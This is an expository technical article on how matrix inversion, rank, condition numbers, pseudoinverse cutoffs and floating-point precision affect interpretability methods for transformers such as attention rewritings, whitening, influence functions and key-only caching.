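# Numerical assumptions in interpretability methods: invertibility, rank, conditioning and pseudoinverses in trained transformers

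## What it means to invert a matrix, and where interpretability does it

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most current work concerns transformers, the networks behind large language models. A transformer consists largely of matrices, and researchers often explain how it works by doing algebra on them. For example, they invert a weight matrix to cancel it, rescale activations by the inverse of their covariance, or infer what a component does from its eigenvalues. These steps are exact in theory, but on a computer their accuracy depends on properties of the particular matrix, and standard software usually returns an answer even when the matrix lacks those properties.

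### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, d is 768. Each layer then adds its output to these vectors, and the running sum at a token position is called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

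Each layer contains a feed-forward block and an attention block. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. Each head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V, all of size d by d_h, and an output matrix W_O of size d_h by d. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and its d_h is 64. If the row x_i is the vector at position i, the head computes a score for each position j up to i by taking the dot product of x_i W_Q and x_j W_K and dividing it by the square root of d_h. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors x_j W_V W_O and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

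*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that only two products matter in this formula: W_Q times the transpose of W_K, which determines where the head looks, and W_V W_O, which determines what it copies. Both products are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, but everything passes through 64 numbers on the way, so neither can have an inverse in any model, trained or untrained. Placing the query matrices of all 12 heads side by side gives a square matrix that might have one. Many recent models share keys and values among groups of heads to save memory, so their combined key and value matrices have fewer columns than rows and can't have an ordinary inverse either.

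Normalisation layers come before the blocks. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto a hyperplane, as Ferrando and colleagues note. LayerNorm's outputs therefore never vary in one of the d directions, so their covariance matrix is singular however much data one collects. RMSNorm, the variant used in models such as Llama 2, skips the subtraction and does not have this problem.

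The unembedding matrix turns the final residual-stream vector into one score per vocabulary token. Elhage and colleagues warn that, despite its name, we should not expect it to be the inverse of the embedding matrix that produced the first vectors. In a model with no layers, the best product of the two matrices would approximate how often one token follows another.

### Singular values, rank and the condition number

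The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) scales space by 3 along one axis and by 0.5 along the other. These two factors are its singular values. Every matrix scales space along some set of perpendicular directions, which are seldom the axes, and may also rotate or reflect it. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The inverse divides by each singular value, so it exists only for a square matrix with no zero singular values, and it magnifies most in the directions that the original matrix shrank most.

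The condition number, written κ, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. For the matrix above it is 6. The matrix B with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001) has singular values of about 2 and 0.00005, so its κ is about 40,000. The equation Bx = (2, 2.0001) has the solution x = (1, 1). If the right-hand side changes to (2, 2), a difference in the fifth significant digit, the solution becomes (2, 0). B is invertible but ill-conditioned. Its inverse has entries near 10,000, and using it loses four or five digits of the data's accuracy.

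A small relative change ε in a matrix with condition number κ can change its inverse by a relative amount of up to about κε (Higham, 2020, *What Is a Condition Number?*). What counts as a large κ depends on the problem. In *What Is the Determinant of a Matrix?*, Higham (2021) quotes Alan Edelman's result that the average of log κ is about log n + 1.537 for an n-by-n matrix of independent standard normal entries. A typical κ is therefore near 4.7n, or roughly 3,600 for a 768-by-768 matrix. A random square matrix of the size used in a transformer is almost certain to be invertible, but its inverse is somewhat sensitive to small changes in the matrix. A random 768-by-64 matrix, the size of a single head's query matrix, has a condition number below 2.

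The condition number of a weight matrix is also partly arbitrary, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying a head's W_Q by any invertible matrix P, and its W_K by the inverse transpose of P, leaves the attention scores exactly the same. A badly conditioned P will generally make W_Q badly conditioned too, without changing the model's behaviour. A large condition number in W_Q is therefore little evidence of what the head does, though it matters when inverting W_Q.

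Effective rank is a smoother measure of how many directions a matrix uses, and it has several definitions. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank of B is barely more than 1. But a high stable rank doesn't guarantee that a matrix can be inverted accurately. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 999 singular values of 1 and one of 0.000000001 has a stable rank of 999 and a condition number of a billion.

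### Floating-point formats

Computers keep only a fixed number of binary digits of each number. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that rounding a number within a format's range can introduce. The ranges and unit roundoffs below come from Carson (2026), *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*.

| Format | Bits | Range | Unit roundoff u | 1/u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
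| bfloat16 | 16 | 10^±38 | 0.004 | about 250 |
| float16 | 16 | 10^±5 | 0.0005 | about 2,000 |
| float32 | 32 | 10^±38 | 6 × 10^−8 | about 17 million |
| float64 | 64 | 10^±308 | 1 × 10^−16 | about 10^16 |

The last column is useful because of a theorem by Gastinel and Kahan, stated by Higham, that the relative distance from a matrix to the nearest singular one is exactly 1/κ. Once κ exceeds 1/u, rounding the entries for storage can be roughly enough to make the matrix singular. For example, both 16-bit formats round the 1.0001 in B to 1, so both rows of the stored matrix are (1, 1) and it is singular. Developers commonly release language models in bfloat16, for which 1/u is about 250, and a typical random matrix of GPT-2's width has a κ well above that.

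A number format's limited range is a separate problem. Carson notes that numbers too small for the format become zeros, and that a matrix can stop being invertible as a result. Arithmetic on float32 matrices also isn't always done at full float32 precision. On recent Nvidia chips, PyTorch, the library most interpretability code uses, can speed up matrix products by keeping only the first 10 bits of each number's fractional part. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that multiplying a matrix by the identity may then change it. This option is off by default for matrix products, but many people turn it on.

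### Pseudoinverse, cutoff and damping

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has singular values 2 and 0. It sends both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (4, 4), so the input can't be recovered from the output. The pseudoinverse divides by the non-zero singular values and leaves the other directions at zero. Here it is the matrix with 0.25 in every position, and it sends (4, 4) back to (2, 2), which is the part of either input that the original matrix doesn't send to zero. *The Pseudoinverse Matrix* (Shiozaki, 2026) lists the four conditions that define the pseudoinverse A⁺ of a matrix A: AA⁺A = A, A⁺AA⁺ = A⁺, and both AA⁺ and A⁺A equal their own conjugate transposes (for real matrices, their transposes). These conditions don't require A⁺A to be the identity, and it isn't the identity for this matrix.

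For a tall matrix A with linearly independent columns, A⁺A is the identity. Proofs about single attention heads use this case. *Keyless Attention* (2026) rewrites attention using the inverse of the value matrix, but it needs a pseudoinverse for single heads because each head's value matrix is tall. Its formula inverts the Gram matrix (the matrix's transpose times the matrix itself), whose condition number is the square of the original matrix's.

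In floating-point arithmetic, a singular value that should be zero usually comes out as a tiny nonzero value, so a pseudoinverse routine needs a cutoff below which it treats singular values as zero. The default cutoff in PyTorch's *torch.linalg.pinv* is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the format's epsilon (about twice the unit roundoff). In float32, this default keeps both singular values of B, and the pseudoinverse has entries near 10,000. A relative cutoff of 0.0001 drops the smaller singular value, and every entry is then close to 0.25.

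For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the default relative cutoff is about 5 × 10^−4 in float32 and 9 × 10^−13 in float64, so a researcher who switches to float64 for safety also inverts singular values that float32 would have discarded. The routine does not accept 16-bit inputs, so researchers have to convert bfloat16 weights to float32 first. The default cutoff then reflects float32's precision, although the weights still carry bfloat16 rounding errors, which are tens of thousands of times larger than float32's.

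Damping is a gentler alternative that adds a small positive multiple of the identity, λI, before inverting. With λ = 0.01, the condition number of B falls from 40,000 to about 200. The two right-hand sides that gave (1, 1) and (2, 0) now give about (0.995, 0.995) and (1.000, 0.990). Both answers solve the original equation only approximately, but they are now close to each other. Damping is only sure to help when the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, as is true of every covariance matrix. For example, adding 0.01 to the diagonal of the invertible matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, −0.01) makes it singular.

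### Singular, rank-deficient and ill-conditioned

Exact singularity, numerical rank-deficiency and ill-conditioning are different properties, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A matrix is exactly singular when it has a zero singular value, as a head's W_V W_O does, regardless of any tolerance. Numerical rank-deficiency depends on a chosen tolerance, below which singular values are ignored. An ill-conditioned matrix has an inverse, but that inverse magnifies errors. B is invertible and ill-conditioned. Its numerical rank is 1 if one ignores singular values below a thousandth of the largest, and 2 if one ignores only those below a millionth. When the singular values fall off smoothly, with no gap between large and small, no tolerance is more natural than any other.

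Default tolerances have given wrong ranks in practice. Brett (2012, *Matrix rank default tolerance*) built random matrices with ten columns and replaced the first column with the sum of the next two, so the true rank was 9. NumPy returned rank 10 in about 8 percent of cases. Its tolerance at the time was the largest singular value times epsilon, without the factor for the matrix's size that PyTorch's pseudoinverse now includes.

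The determinant is zero exactly when a matrix is singular, but it is useless for judging the other two properties. If the identity in 1,000 dimensions is multiplied by 0.1, its determinant is 10^−1000, which float64 rounds to zero, yet its condition number is 1 and inverting it means multiplying by 10. MathWorks' manual page for MATLAB's *det* function gives a similar example, 0.0001 times the 10-by-10 identity, whose determinant is 10^−40. B has a determinant of 0.0001, the same as 0.01 times the two-by-two identity, which is perfectly conditioned. A badly conditioned matrix can also have a determinant far from zero, since multiplying B by 100 raises its determinant to 1 but leaves κ at 40,000.

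Software does not reliably detect bad inversions. PyTorch's *torch.linalg.inv_ex* reports a failure only when a diagonal entry of an intermediate factor is exactly zero. According to PyTorch's documentation, solvers and inverses "may silently return incorrect results" for matrices that are close to singular. A silent failure is a run that raises no error and produces plausible results even though a numerical assumption behind it does not hold.

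Rounding can make a singular matrix invertible. The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (1/3, 1) is singular because its second row is a third of its first, but no binary format can hold 1/3 exactly. Float16 rounds it down to 1365/4096, and the stored matrix has an inverse with rows (4096, −12288) and (−1365, 4096). Bfloat16 rounds it up to 171/512, which gives an inverse with rows (−512, 1536) and (171, −512). The two inverses have opposite signs in every entry. A researcher who loads either copy, converts it to float32 and inverts it will get these numbers without a warning. Multiplying the inverse by the stored matrix gives exactly the identity, so the residual is zero, and the default pseudoinverse cutoff does not catch the problem either.

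### Which methods depend on this

Exact rewritings of attention replace a model's weights with different ones that compute the same function. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2025) absorbs the full query matrix into the layer's input and multiplies the key and value matrices by the query matrix's inverse to compensate. It assumes that this inverse exists because invertibility "holds for almost every square matrix".

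Several other methods invert a matrix computed from data. Maps that predict a later residual-stream vector from an earlier one are usually fitted by least squares, which implicitly inverts the Gram matrix of the earlier vectors. Whitening divides activations by their standard deviation in each direction, so that every direction has variance one. Closed-form model editing changes a learned fact with a weight update whose formula typically contains the inverse covariance of a layer's inputs. Influence functions invert the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, to estimate how the model would differ if a training example had been absent.

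Computing eigenvalue scores does not require inverting a matrix. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Elhage and colleagues suggest that heads with large negative eigenvalues in the value-output product may delete information from the residual stream, if they attend mainly to the current token. This interpretation requires eigenvalues that change little when the weights change slightly, which a nonsymmetric matrix may not have.

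| Method | What it inverts | What it assumes | What a user sees if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rewritings of attention | A query, key or value matrix | Full rank and a moderate condition number | Very large new weights, and outputs that drift from the original model's |
| Maps fitted between layers | The Gram matrix of the earlier activations | Activations that vary in every direction | A close fit on the fitting data and poor predictions on new text |
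| Whitening | The square root of a covariance matrix | No direction with almost no variance | Noise at full size, which can pass for structure |
| Eigenvalue scores | Nothing | Eigenvalues that barely move when the weights do | A definite score that a slight change in the weights would alter |
| Influence functions | The Hessian, usually with damping | No zero or negative curvature left after damping | A believable ranking of training examples that retraining does not bear out |
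| Closed-form model editing | The covariance of a layer's inputs | Enough data to estimate it, and no division by a number near zero | A successful edit, with damage to unrelated outputs |

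## What theory says about errors in inverses and pseudoinverses

### How far an error can grow

Suppose that Ax = b for an invertible matrix A, and that an error Δb in b changes the solution by Δx. Then AΔx = Δb, so Δx = A⁻¹Δb. Write ‖A‖ for the largest singular value of A, which makes ‖A⁻¹‖ one over the smallest. Δx is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ times as long as Δb, and b is at most ‖A‖ times as long as x. Together these give

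‖Δx‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ ‖Δb‖ / ‖b‖.

The relative error in the solution is at most κ times the relative error in the data. Kahan's *Numerical Linear Algebra* (1966) derives a similar bound for errors in the matrix. If A has relative error ε and κε is below 1, the relative error in the solution is at most κε/(1 − κε). Once κε reaches 1, the perturbed matrix may be singular and there is no bound.

For a matrix with κ = 100,000, rounding to bfloat16 makes κε about 400, so theory does not guarantee even one correct digit. In float32, κε is about 0.006, which leaves about two correct digits, and in float64 it is about 10^−11, which leaves about eleven. Kahan's rule of thumb is to carry log₁₀ κ more decimal digits than the answer needs, which is five here. These estimates omit a factor that grows with the matrix size n. Higham (2022), in *Numerical Stability of Algorithms at Extreme Scale and Low Precisions*,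 writes the usual bound as f(n)u, where u is the unit roundoff, and notes that n and u are both getting larger.

The bound describes the worst case. A reader of Higham's page on condition numbers pointed out that a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10^−10 has a κ of 10^10, yet solving with it takes one division per unknown and loses almost no accuracy. Higham replied that componentwise condition numbers, which measure errors entry by entry, handle such cases, and cited chapter 7 of *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*. So a large κ sometimes means only that the matrix's rows or columns differ greatly in size. Interpretability researchers can cause this when they fold a normalisation layer's learned factors into the next weight matrix, because folding rescales that matrix's rows.

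Eigenvalues cannot replace singular values in estimating κ. *Seven Sins of Numerical Linear Algebra* (Higham, 2022) gives the example of an n × n triangular matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −1s above it. All its eigenvalues are 1, but its inverse has an entry of 2^(n−2). At n = 64, that entry is about 5 × 10^18, and changing one of the matrix's zeros to −2^−62 would make it singular.

### Small residuals and wrong answers

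A natural way to check a solution is to put it back into the equation. Kahan shows how badly this can go with the system

0.2161x + 0.1441y = 0.1440
1.2969x + 0.8648y = 0.8642.

The candidate x = 0.9911, y = −0.4870 satisfies both equations to within 0.00000001. The only pair of four-decimal numbers that does better is the exact solution, x = 2, y = −2, so the candidate has no correct digits. The error equals A⁻¹ times the residual, and κ here is over 200 million.

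A good solver should produce small residuals whether or not its answer is accurate. Kahan summarises James Wilkinson's result about Gaussian elimination, the standard method. If the coefficients used as divisors are chosen carefully, the computed solution exactly solves a system whose matrix differs from A by little more than rounding error. The residual is then small even when A is very ill-conditioned.

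The situation is better for a whole inverse. If Z is a computed inverse of A, then Z − A⁻¹ = (ZA − I)A⁻¹, so the relative error in Z is at most ‖ZA − I‖. The same bound holds with AZ − I, although Kahan warns that the two residuals can differ by a factor of up to κ. A residual near zero therefore shows that Z is close to the inverse of the stored matrix. It does not show whether inverting that matrix was sensible. The rounded copies of the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (1/3, 1) had inverses with zero residual, though the original matrix was singular.

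A residual can also be large when the forward error is small. *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) tests, on 50,000 examples, a small transformer trained to invert 5-by-5 matrices. The prediction times the input matrix was within 5 percent of the identity in 89.0 percent of cases, but the prediction was within 5 percent of the true inverse in 98.2 percent. Most predictions that failed the residual test were therefore close to the true inverse. They failed because multiplying by the input matrix can magnify a relative error in its inverse by up to κ, the matrix's condition number. The average κ was 15.8 for predictions that passed and 640.5 for those that failed. Predicting that the model would pass whenever κ was below 62, and fail otherwise, was correct in 98.0 percent of cases.

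### A well-conditioned problem with an unstable algorithm

The condition number κ is a property of the problem, but an algorithm can add errors of its own. The Netlib guide to LAPACK, a standard library of matrix routines, calls an algorithm backward stable if its output is the exact answer for a slightly different input. The error in the output is then roughly κ times that difference. An unstable algorithm can give a useless answer even when κ is small. Kahan gives a well-conditioned system of three equations in which elimination begins by dividing by a tiny coefficient. In eight-digit arithmetic, this step wipes out the data in the other two equations. Dividing by a larger coefficient first avoids the problem.

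Some language models, including Qwen3.6 and Kimi Linear, use a form of linear attention, which avoids comparing every token with every other. They process text in chunks, typically of 16 to 128 tokens, and for each chunk they invert a matrix I + L, where L has nonzero entries only below the diagonal. Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* that no entry of the inverse exceeds 1 in absolute value. The condition number κ is therefore at most n² for a chunk of n tokens, or 4,096 for 64 tokens, which float32 can handle.

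One fast way to compute the inverse of I + L uses the formula I − L + L² − L³ + …, which stops at L^(n−1) because all higher powers of L are zero. Repeated squaring computes this sum with only a few matrix products, which suits AI chips. The formula is exact, but its terms can be enormous. Suppose every entry of L below the diagonal is 1, as happens when all tokens in a chunk have the same key vector and the model applies no scaling. The inverse then has 1s on the diagonal, −1s directly below it and zeros elsewhere. But with 64 tokens, L³² has an entry of about 5 × 10^17, and storing it in float32 can introduce an error of more than ten billion. The huge terms would cancel in exact arithmetic, but in float32 their rounding errors remain in the result.

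When Sobczyk and colleagues used this algorithm in Qwen3.6, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 76.1 percent to 0.2 percent, far below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. Three more stable algorithms scored between 75.2 and 75.7 percent. One of them also uses the unstable formula, but only on small diagonal blocks, where the powers cannot grow much. Stopping an iterative method after six steps instead of twelve lowered three models' scores by between 3.8 and 16.6 percentage points.

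This failure was easy to see because the model depended on the inverse to answer questions. When a researcher inverts a weight matrix only to study it, the model's answers don't change, so an equally bad inverse could go unnoticed. Most interpretability code calls well-tested library routines, so ill-conditioning is probably a more common problem there than a faulty inversion routine. Custom inverses written for speed are at risk of both.

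### Multiplying a matrix by its transpose

Any matrix W equals UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. Then WWᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so its singular values and condition number are the squares of W's. If W has condition number κ = 100,000, then WWᵀ has κ = 10^10. We can still invert WWᵀ in float64, but with about six correct digits instead of eleven, and in float32 we can't guarantee any.

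Higham's example is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (ε, 0). Its transpose times the matrix itself has rows (1 + ε², 1) and (1, 1). With ε = 0.0001, the original matrix has a κ of about 20,000, so solving equations with it in float32 gives roughly three correct digits. But ε² is 10^−8, and float32 rounds 1 + 10^−8 to 1. The stored product is then a matrix of 1s, which is singular and no longer depends on ε.

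Kahan recounts that this squaring misled John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, who in 1947 and 1951 saw substantial risks in inverting matrices much larger than 20 by 20. Their error analysis was mostly correct, but they had computed A⁻¹ as (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

Fitting a linear map between layers by solving with the Gram matrix has the same weakness. For least squares, Higham recommends QR factorisation, which works on the data directly and is always numerically stable. In whitening, rounding can also turn a tiny positive eigenvalue of the covariance matrix negative, and the inverse square root then has no real value. Researchers often accumulate a covariance matrix anyway, because millions of activation vectors don't fit in memory. Accumulating it in float64 limits the rounding error.

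### Why the pseudoinverse jumps

The matrix diag(1, 0), with 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is its own pseudoinverse, because a pseudoinverse leaves zero singular values at zero. For any nonzero e, the pseudoinverse of diag(1, e) is diag(1, 1/e). When e = 0.000001, the two matrices differ by a millionth, but their pseudoinverses differ by a million. As e approaches zero, the matrices get closer together and their pseudoinverses get further apart. The documentation of *torch_pinverse*, an R routine, warns that the pseudoinverse need not be continuous and has derivatives only where the rank is constant.

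G. W. Stewart and Per-Åke Wedin worked out the general rule around 1970. If A and B have the same rank, then

‖B⁺ − A⁺‖ ≤ 1.62 ‖A⁺‖ ‖B⁺‖ ‖B − A‖,

where 1.62 stands for (1 + √5)/2. Small changes in the matrix then cause only small changes in the pseudoinverse, apart from the usual magnification by κ. If the ranks differ, the pseudoinverses are at least 1/‖B − A‖ apart, as they are in the example with e.

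A full-rank matrix meets the equal-rank requirement as long as the perturbation is smaller than its smallest singular value, because a perturbation that small can't lower the rank and none can raise it. A single head's query matrix usually has full rank. If a matrix has less than full rank, almost every perturbation raises its rank, and ordinary rounding is enough to do so. For example, multiplying the two factors of a GPT-2 small head's value-output product in float32 generally produces hundreds of tiny nonzero singular values in addition to the 64 genuine ones. A pseudoinverse that inverts these tiny values consists mostly of magnified rounding error.

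The pseudoinverse of some matrix products can be computed without choosing a cutoff for small singular values. Higham (2023), in *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?*, notes that (AB)⁺ = B⁺A⁺ does not hold in general but holds if both factors have rank equal to the dimension they share. If W_V and W_O both have rank 64, one can therefore compute (W_V W_O)⁺ as W_O⁺W_V⁺ without forming the 768-by-768 product W_V W_O. Each factor has full rank, so none of its singular values has to be discarded as rounding error.

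### What a cutoff decides

In other cases the result depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose the largest singular value is 1 and the cutoff is 0.001. A singular value of 0.00101 contributes a factor of 990 to the pseudoinverse, while one of 0.00099 contributes nothing. This matters little when a wide gap separates the large and small singular values, because any cutoff inside the gap keeps the same directions. Small perturbations don't change how many directions are kept either, since no singular value moves by more than the size of the perturbation, though singular vectors can move much further. *Rank Degeneracy and Least Squares Problems* (Golub, Klema and Stewart, 1976) defines numerical rank for matrices close to one of lower rank.

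When the singular values fall off smoothly, some of them usually lie near the cutoff, so a tiny change in the weights can include or exclude a direction that contributes heavily to the answer. Damping avoids this abrupt change, commonly by replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), which falls gradually to zero as σ does. However, damping introduces a small error in every direction, and the user still has to choose λ.

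Common libraries use very different default cutoffs. SciPy now uses the same kind of size-dependent rule as PyTorch. So does the Array API, a shared standard for numerical libraries, according to Data APIs' *array api.linalg.pinv*. Earlier versions of SciPy's *pinv* multiplied epsilon by a thousand in single precision and by a million in double. NumPy uses 10^−15 unless the user asks for the Array API rule, and NVIDIA's cuPyNumeric uses 10^−5. The table shows the cutoff each rule gives for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, as a fraction of the largest singular value.

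| Library | Cutoff in float32 | Cutoff in float64 |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 10^−15 | 10^−15 |
| PyTorch, current SciPy | 5 × 10^−4 | 9 × 10^−13 |
| Earlier SciPy | 1 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−10 |
| NVIDIA cuPyNumeric | 10^−5 | 10^−5 |

NumPy's default cutoff of 10^−15 is far too small for float32 data, where a singular value that should be zero often comes out near 10^−8 or 10^−7 of the largest. For the value-output product above, PyTorch's default would normally discard these spurious singular values, while NumPy's would invert them. The choice of cutoff also matters for singular values that aren't rounding errors. If those of a 4,096-by-4,096 float32 matrix fall smoothly from 1 to 0.000001, PyTorch's pseudoinverse magnifies no direction by a factor of more than about 2,000, while NumPy's magnifies one by about a million. Two researchers who run the same formula on the same weights could therefore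 report different results without either seeing a warning.

### Are the stored weights exact?

A serious objection to applying these bounds to a model's weights is that a released bfloat16 matrix contains exactly the numbers the model multiplies by, not approximations to a truer matrix. If it has an inverse, anyone can compute that inverse as accurately as they like by carrying more digits. For the matrix with κ = 100,000, converting the stored weights to float64 and inverting them there gives about eleven correct digits, so the bfloat16 figure of 400 doesn't apply. Measured data are different because their entries are approximate. Kahan remarks that if someone had rounded the coefficients of the two-equation system above to four decimals, the rounding error would be 10,000 times the distance to the nearest singular matrix. One could then question whether it makes sense to solve the system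 at all.

This objection is largely right for exact rewritings of attention. Karbevski and Mijoski's construction needs an inverse of the actual query matrix, and float64 is usually precise enough to compute it. But if the rewritten weights are rounded to bfloat16 to run the new model, the relative error in the outputs can be up to about κ times the relative rounding error in the weights.

The objection is weaker when a researcher uses the inverse to explain what a component does. For example, the float16 copy of the earlier matrix with rows (1, 3) and (1/3, 1) sends the row vector (1, 1) to about (1.3333, 4), and the bfloat16 copy sends it to about (1.3340, 4). A network would behave almost the same with either copy, yet their inverses have opposite signs in every entry, so an explanation based on those signs would reverse. Each inverse is correct for its own copy, but an explanation does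 not account for a network's behaviour if it changes under a perturbation too small to change that behaviour.

This reply works only if measurements show that the perturbation is harmless. A model running in bfloat16 also rounds its activations, so its behaviour already includes some numerical noise. *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives a worst-case bound on how such noise builds up from layer to layer. The bound grows with the condition number of the product of the key and query matrices, and exponentially with depth. It covers only single-head attention with square matrices, and for the narrow heads of GPT-2, whose key-query products are singular, the formula would give infinity. In simulations of 40-layer transformers with random weights, the average error grew almost exponentially, but the median error was orders of magnitude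 smaller, so a worst-case bound is a poor guide to how much a typical output will move.

A small singular value doesn't prove that a direction is unimportant. If a model's activations are a thousand times larger along one direction than along the others, a singular value of 0.001 for that direction still produces an output of ordinary size. Determining whether a perturbation is harmless requires running the perturbed model on real text and comparing its outputs with the original model's.

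## Proofs that rest on almost every matrix being invertible

Several methods for rewriting or analysing transformers require a matrix to be invertible, and their proofs usually rely on the fact that almost every square matrix is. This does not establish how accurate the computed inverse will be.

### Why a trained matrix is almost surely invertible

A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is singular exactly when ad − bc = 0. Its four entries define a point in four-dimensional space, where the singular matrices form a three-dimensional surface. This surface has zero volume in that space, much as a flat sheet has none in a room. The determinant of a larger matrix is also a polynomial in its entries, and the set of points where a nonzero polynomial equals zero has zero volume. The singular matrices therefore have measure zero. If the entries come from a distribution with a density, such as the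 normal distribution, the probability of drawing a singular matrix is zero.

Training changes the entries, so the argument needs another step, which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) provide in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Gradient descent replaces the parameters θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Suppose the network consists of real-analytic functions, meaning functions that equal a power series near every point. Then, outside a set of parameters of measure zero, the update can't map a region of positive volume to one of zero volume. If the distribution of the initial parameters has a density, the distribution therefore still has one after any finite number of steps, and a square query matrix is still invertible with probability one.

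The argument applies only to matrices whose entries can vary freely, so it doesn't cover a head's value-output product, which is singular by construction. Researchers can also make an invertible matrix singular without changing what the model computes. The entries of each vector centred by LayerNorm sum to zero, so after folding the layer's learned factors into W_Q, researchers can subtract each column's mean from that column without changing the queries. Some interpretability software does this when it loads a model. The resulting W_Q sends the vector of ones to zero, so it has no inverse.

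Strictly, the argument doesn't apply to stored weights either, because a computer can represent only finitely many matrices, and a finite set has measure zero, just as the set of singular matrices does. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) acknowledges that in finite-precision arithmetic the parameters lie on a grid, where the proof's assumption about training updates fails. In very coarse formats, small matrices are often singular. For example, 8 of the 16 two-by-two matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1 are singular. But a large matrix with tens of thousands of possible values per entry is still extremely unlikely to be exactly singular, so in practice the conclusion nearly always holds.

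### How close a random matrix comes to being singular

If we measure the size of a change by its largest singular value, the distance from a matrix A to the nearest singular matrix is A's smallest singular value, σ_min. A maps every unit vector to a vector of length at least σ_min. A change E of size less than σ_min can cancel only part of that length, so A + E sends no unit vector to zero. A change of size σ_min is enough to make A singular. If v is a unit vector for which Av has length σ_min, then E = −(Av)vᵀ has size σ_min, and A + E sends v to zero. Dividing σ_min by A's largest singular value gives the relative distance of 1/κ from the first section.

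A matrix whose smallest singular value, σ_min, is 10⁻³⁰ is invertible, although a change of size 10⁻³⁰ could make it singular. The set of singular matrices has zero volume, but the set of matrices within a small distance of them does not, so a random matrix has a real chance of being nearly singular. For a large n-by-n matrix of independent standard normal entries, the largest singular value is close to 2√n, and Edelman showed that σ_min falls below ε/√n with probability about ε when ε is small. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, therefore exceeds 100n about 2 percent of the time.

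The typical κ of a random n × n matrix is about 4.7n, or roughly 600 for n = 128, 9,500 for n = 2,048 and 19,000 for n = 4,096. A model has many matrices, and some can have a much larger κ. Among 32 independent random matrices of width 4,096, the median for the largest κ is about 380,000. These figures are only a baseline, since training can make a matrix better or worse conditioned than a random one.

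### Computing values from keys

When a language model generates text, it normally stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Graef and Wasielewski (2025), in *Slim attention*, propose storing only the keys. Let X hold the layer's inputs, one row per token, and place the matrices of all heads side by side. Then K = XW_K and V = XW_V. If W_K is square and invertible, X = KW_K⁻¹, and so

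V = K(W_K⁻¹W_V).

A developer can compute the matrix in parentheses once and store it in place of W_V, which halves the memory needed for earlier tokens. The paper justifies the inverse by saying that a large matrix is extremely unlikely to have a determinant of exactly 0.

Graef and Wasielewski also test the inversion on SmolLM2-1.7B, which has 24 layers and a width of 2,048. For each layer, their code converts the weights to float64, computes W_K⁻¹W_V, multiplies the result by W_K, and checks whether this reproduces W_V. The check uses NumPy's *allclose* function, which by default tolerates an error of about 0.001 percent in each entry.

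This residual test is lenient. The relative residual in float64 should be at most around κ × 10⁻¹⁶, apart from a factor that depends on the matrix size, so a W_K with a κ of a billion would probably pass. The test confirms that the formula works when every number has 16 digits. But a deployed model usually stores its keys in 16 bits, and the inverse then magnifies their rounding errors.

How much this matters depends on κ. If W_K were a random matrix of SmolLM2's width, the worst-case bound on the error from bfloat16 keys would be 0.004 × 9,500, or 38 times the size of the correct answer. Rounding errors rarely all point in the worst direction, and errors in random directions would typically change the recovered values by on the order of 10 percent. That is still too large for a method meant to be mathematically identical to ordinary attention. A direct test would compute values from rounded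 keys and compare them with the original values.

Many models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, a technique called RoPE. Graef and Wasielewski undo this by rotating in the opposite direction, which is numerically safe because a rotation has a κ of 1.

For models whose key matrices have more columns than rows, Graef and Wasielewski use a right inverse, W_Kᵀ(W_KW_Kᵀ)⁻¹, which gives the identity when W_K multiplies it from the left. The formula squares W_K's condition number, κ, but a random matrix with r times as many columns as rows has a κ of only about (√r + 1)/(√r − 1). For T5-11B, a Google model with r = 16, κ would be about 1.7 and its square less than 3. For CodeGemma-7B, where r is 4/3, κ would be about 14 and its square about 190, which float32 can handle easily. If training has not made these matrices much worse conditioned than random ones, the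 wide case is safer than the square one, even with the squaring.

A variant for models with a separate encoder, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, depends more heavily on a single inverse. It recovers the encoder's output from one decoder layer's keys, then folds that layer's W_K⁻¹ into the key and value matrices of the other layers, so a badly conditioned W_K in that layer would affect the whole decoder.

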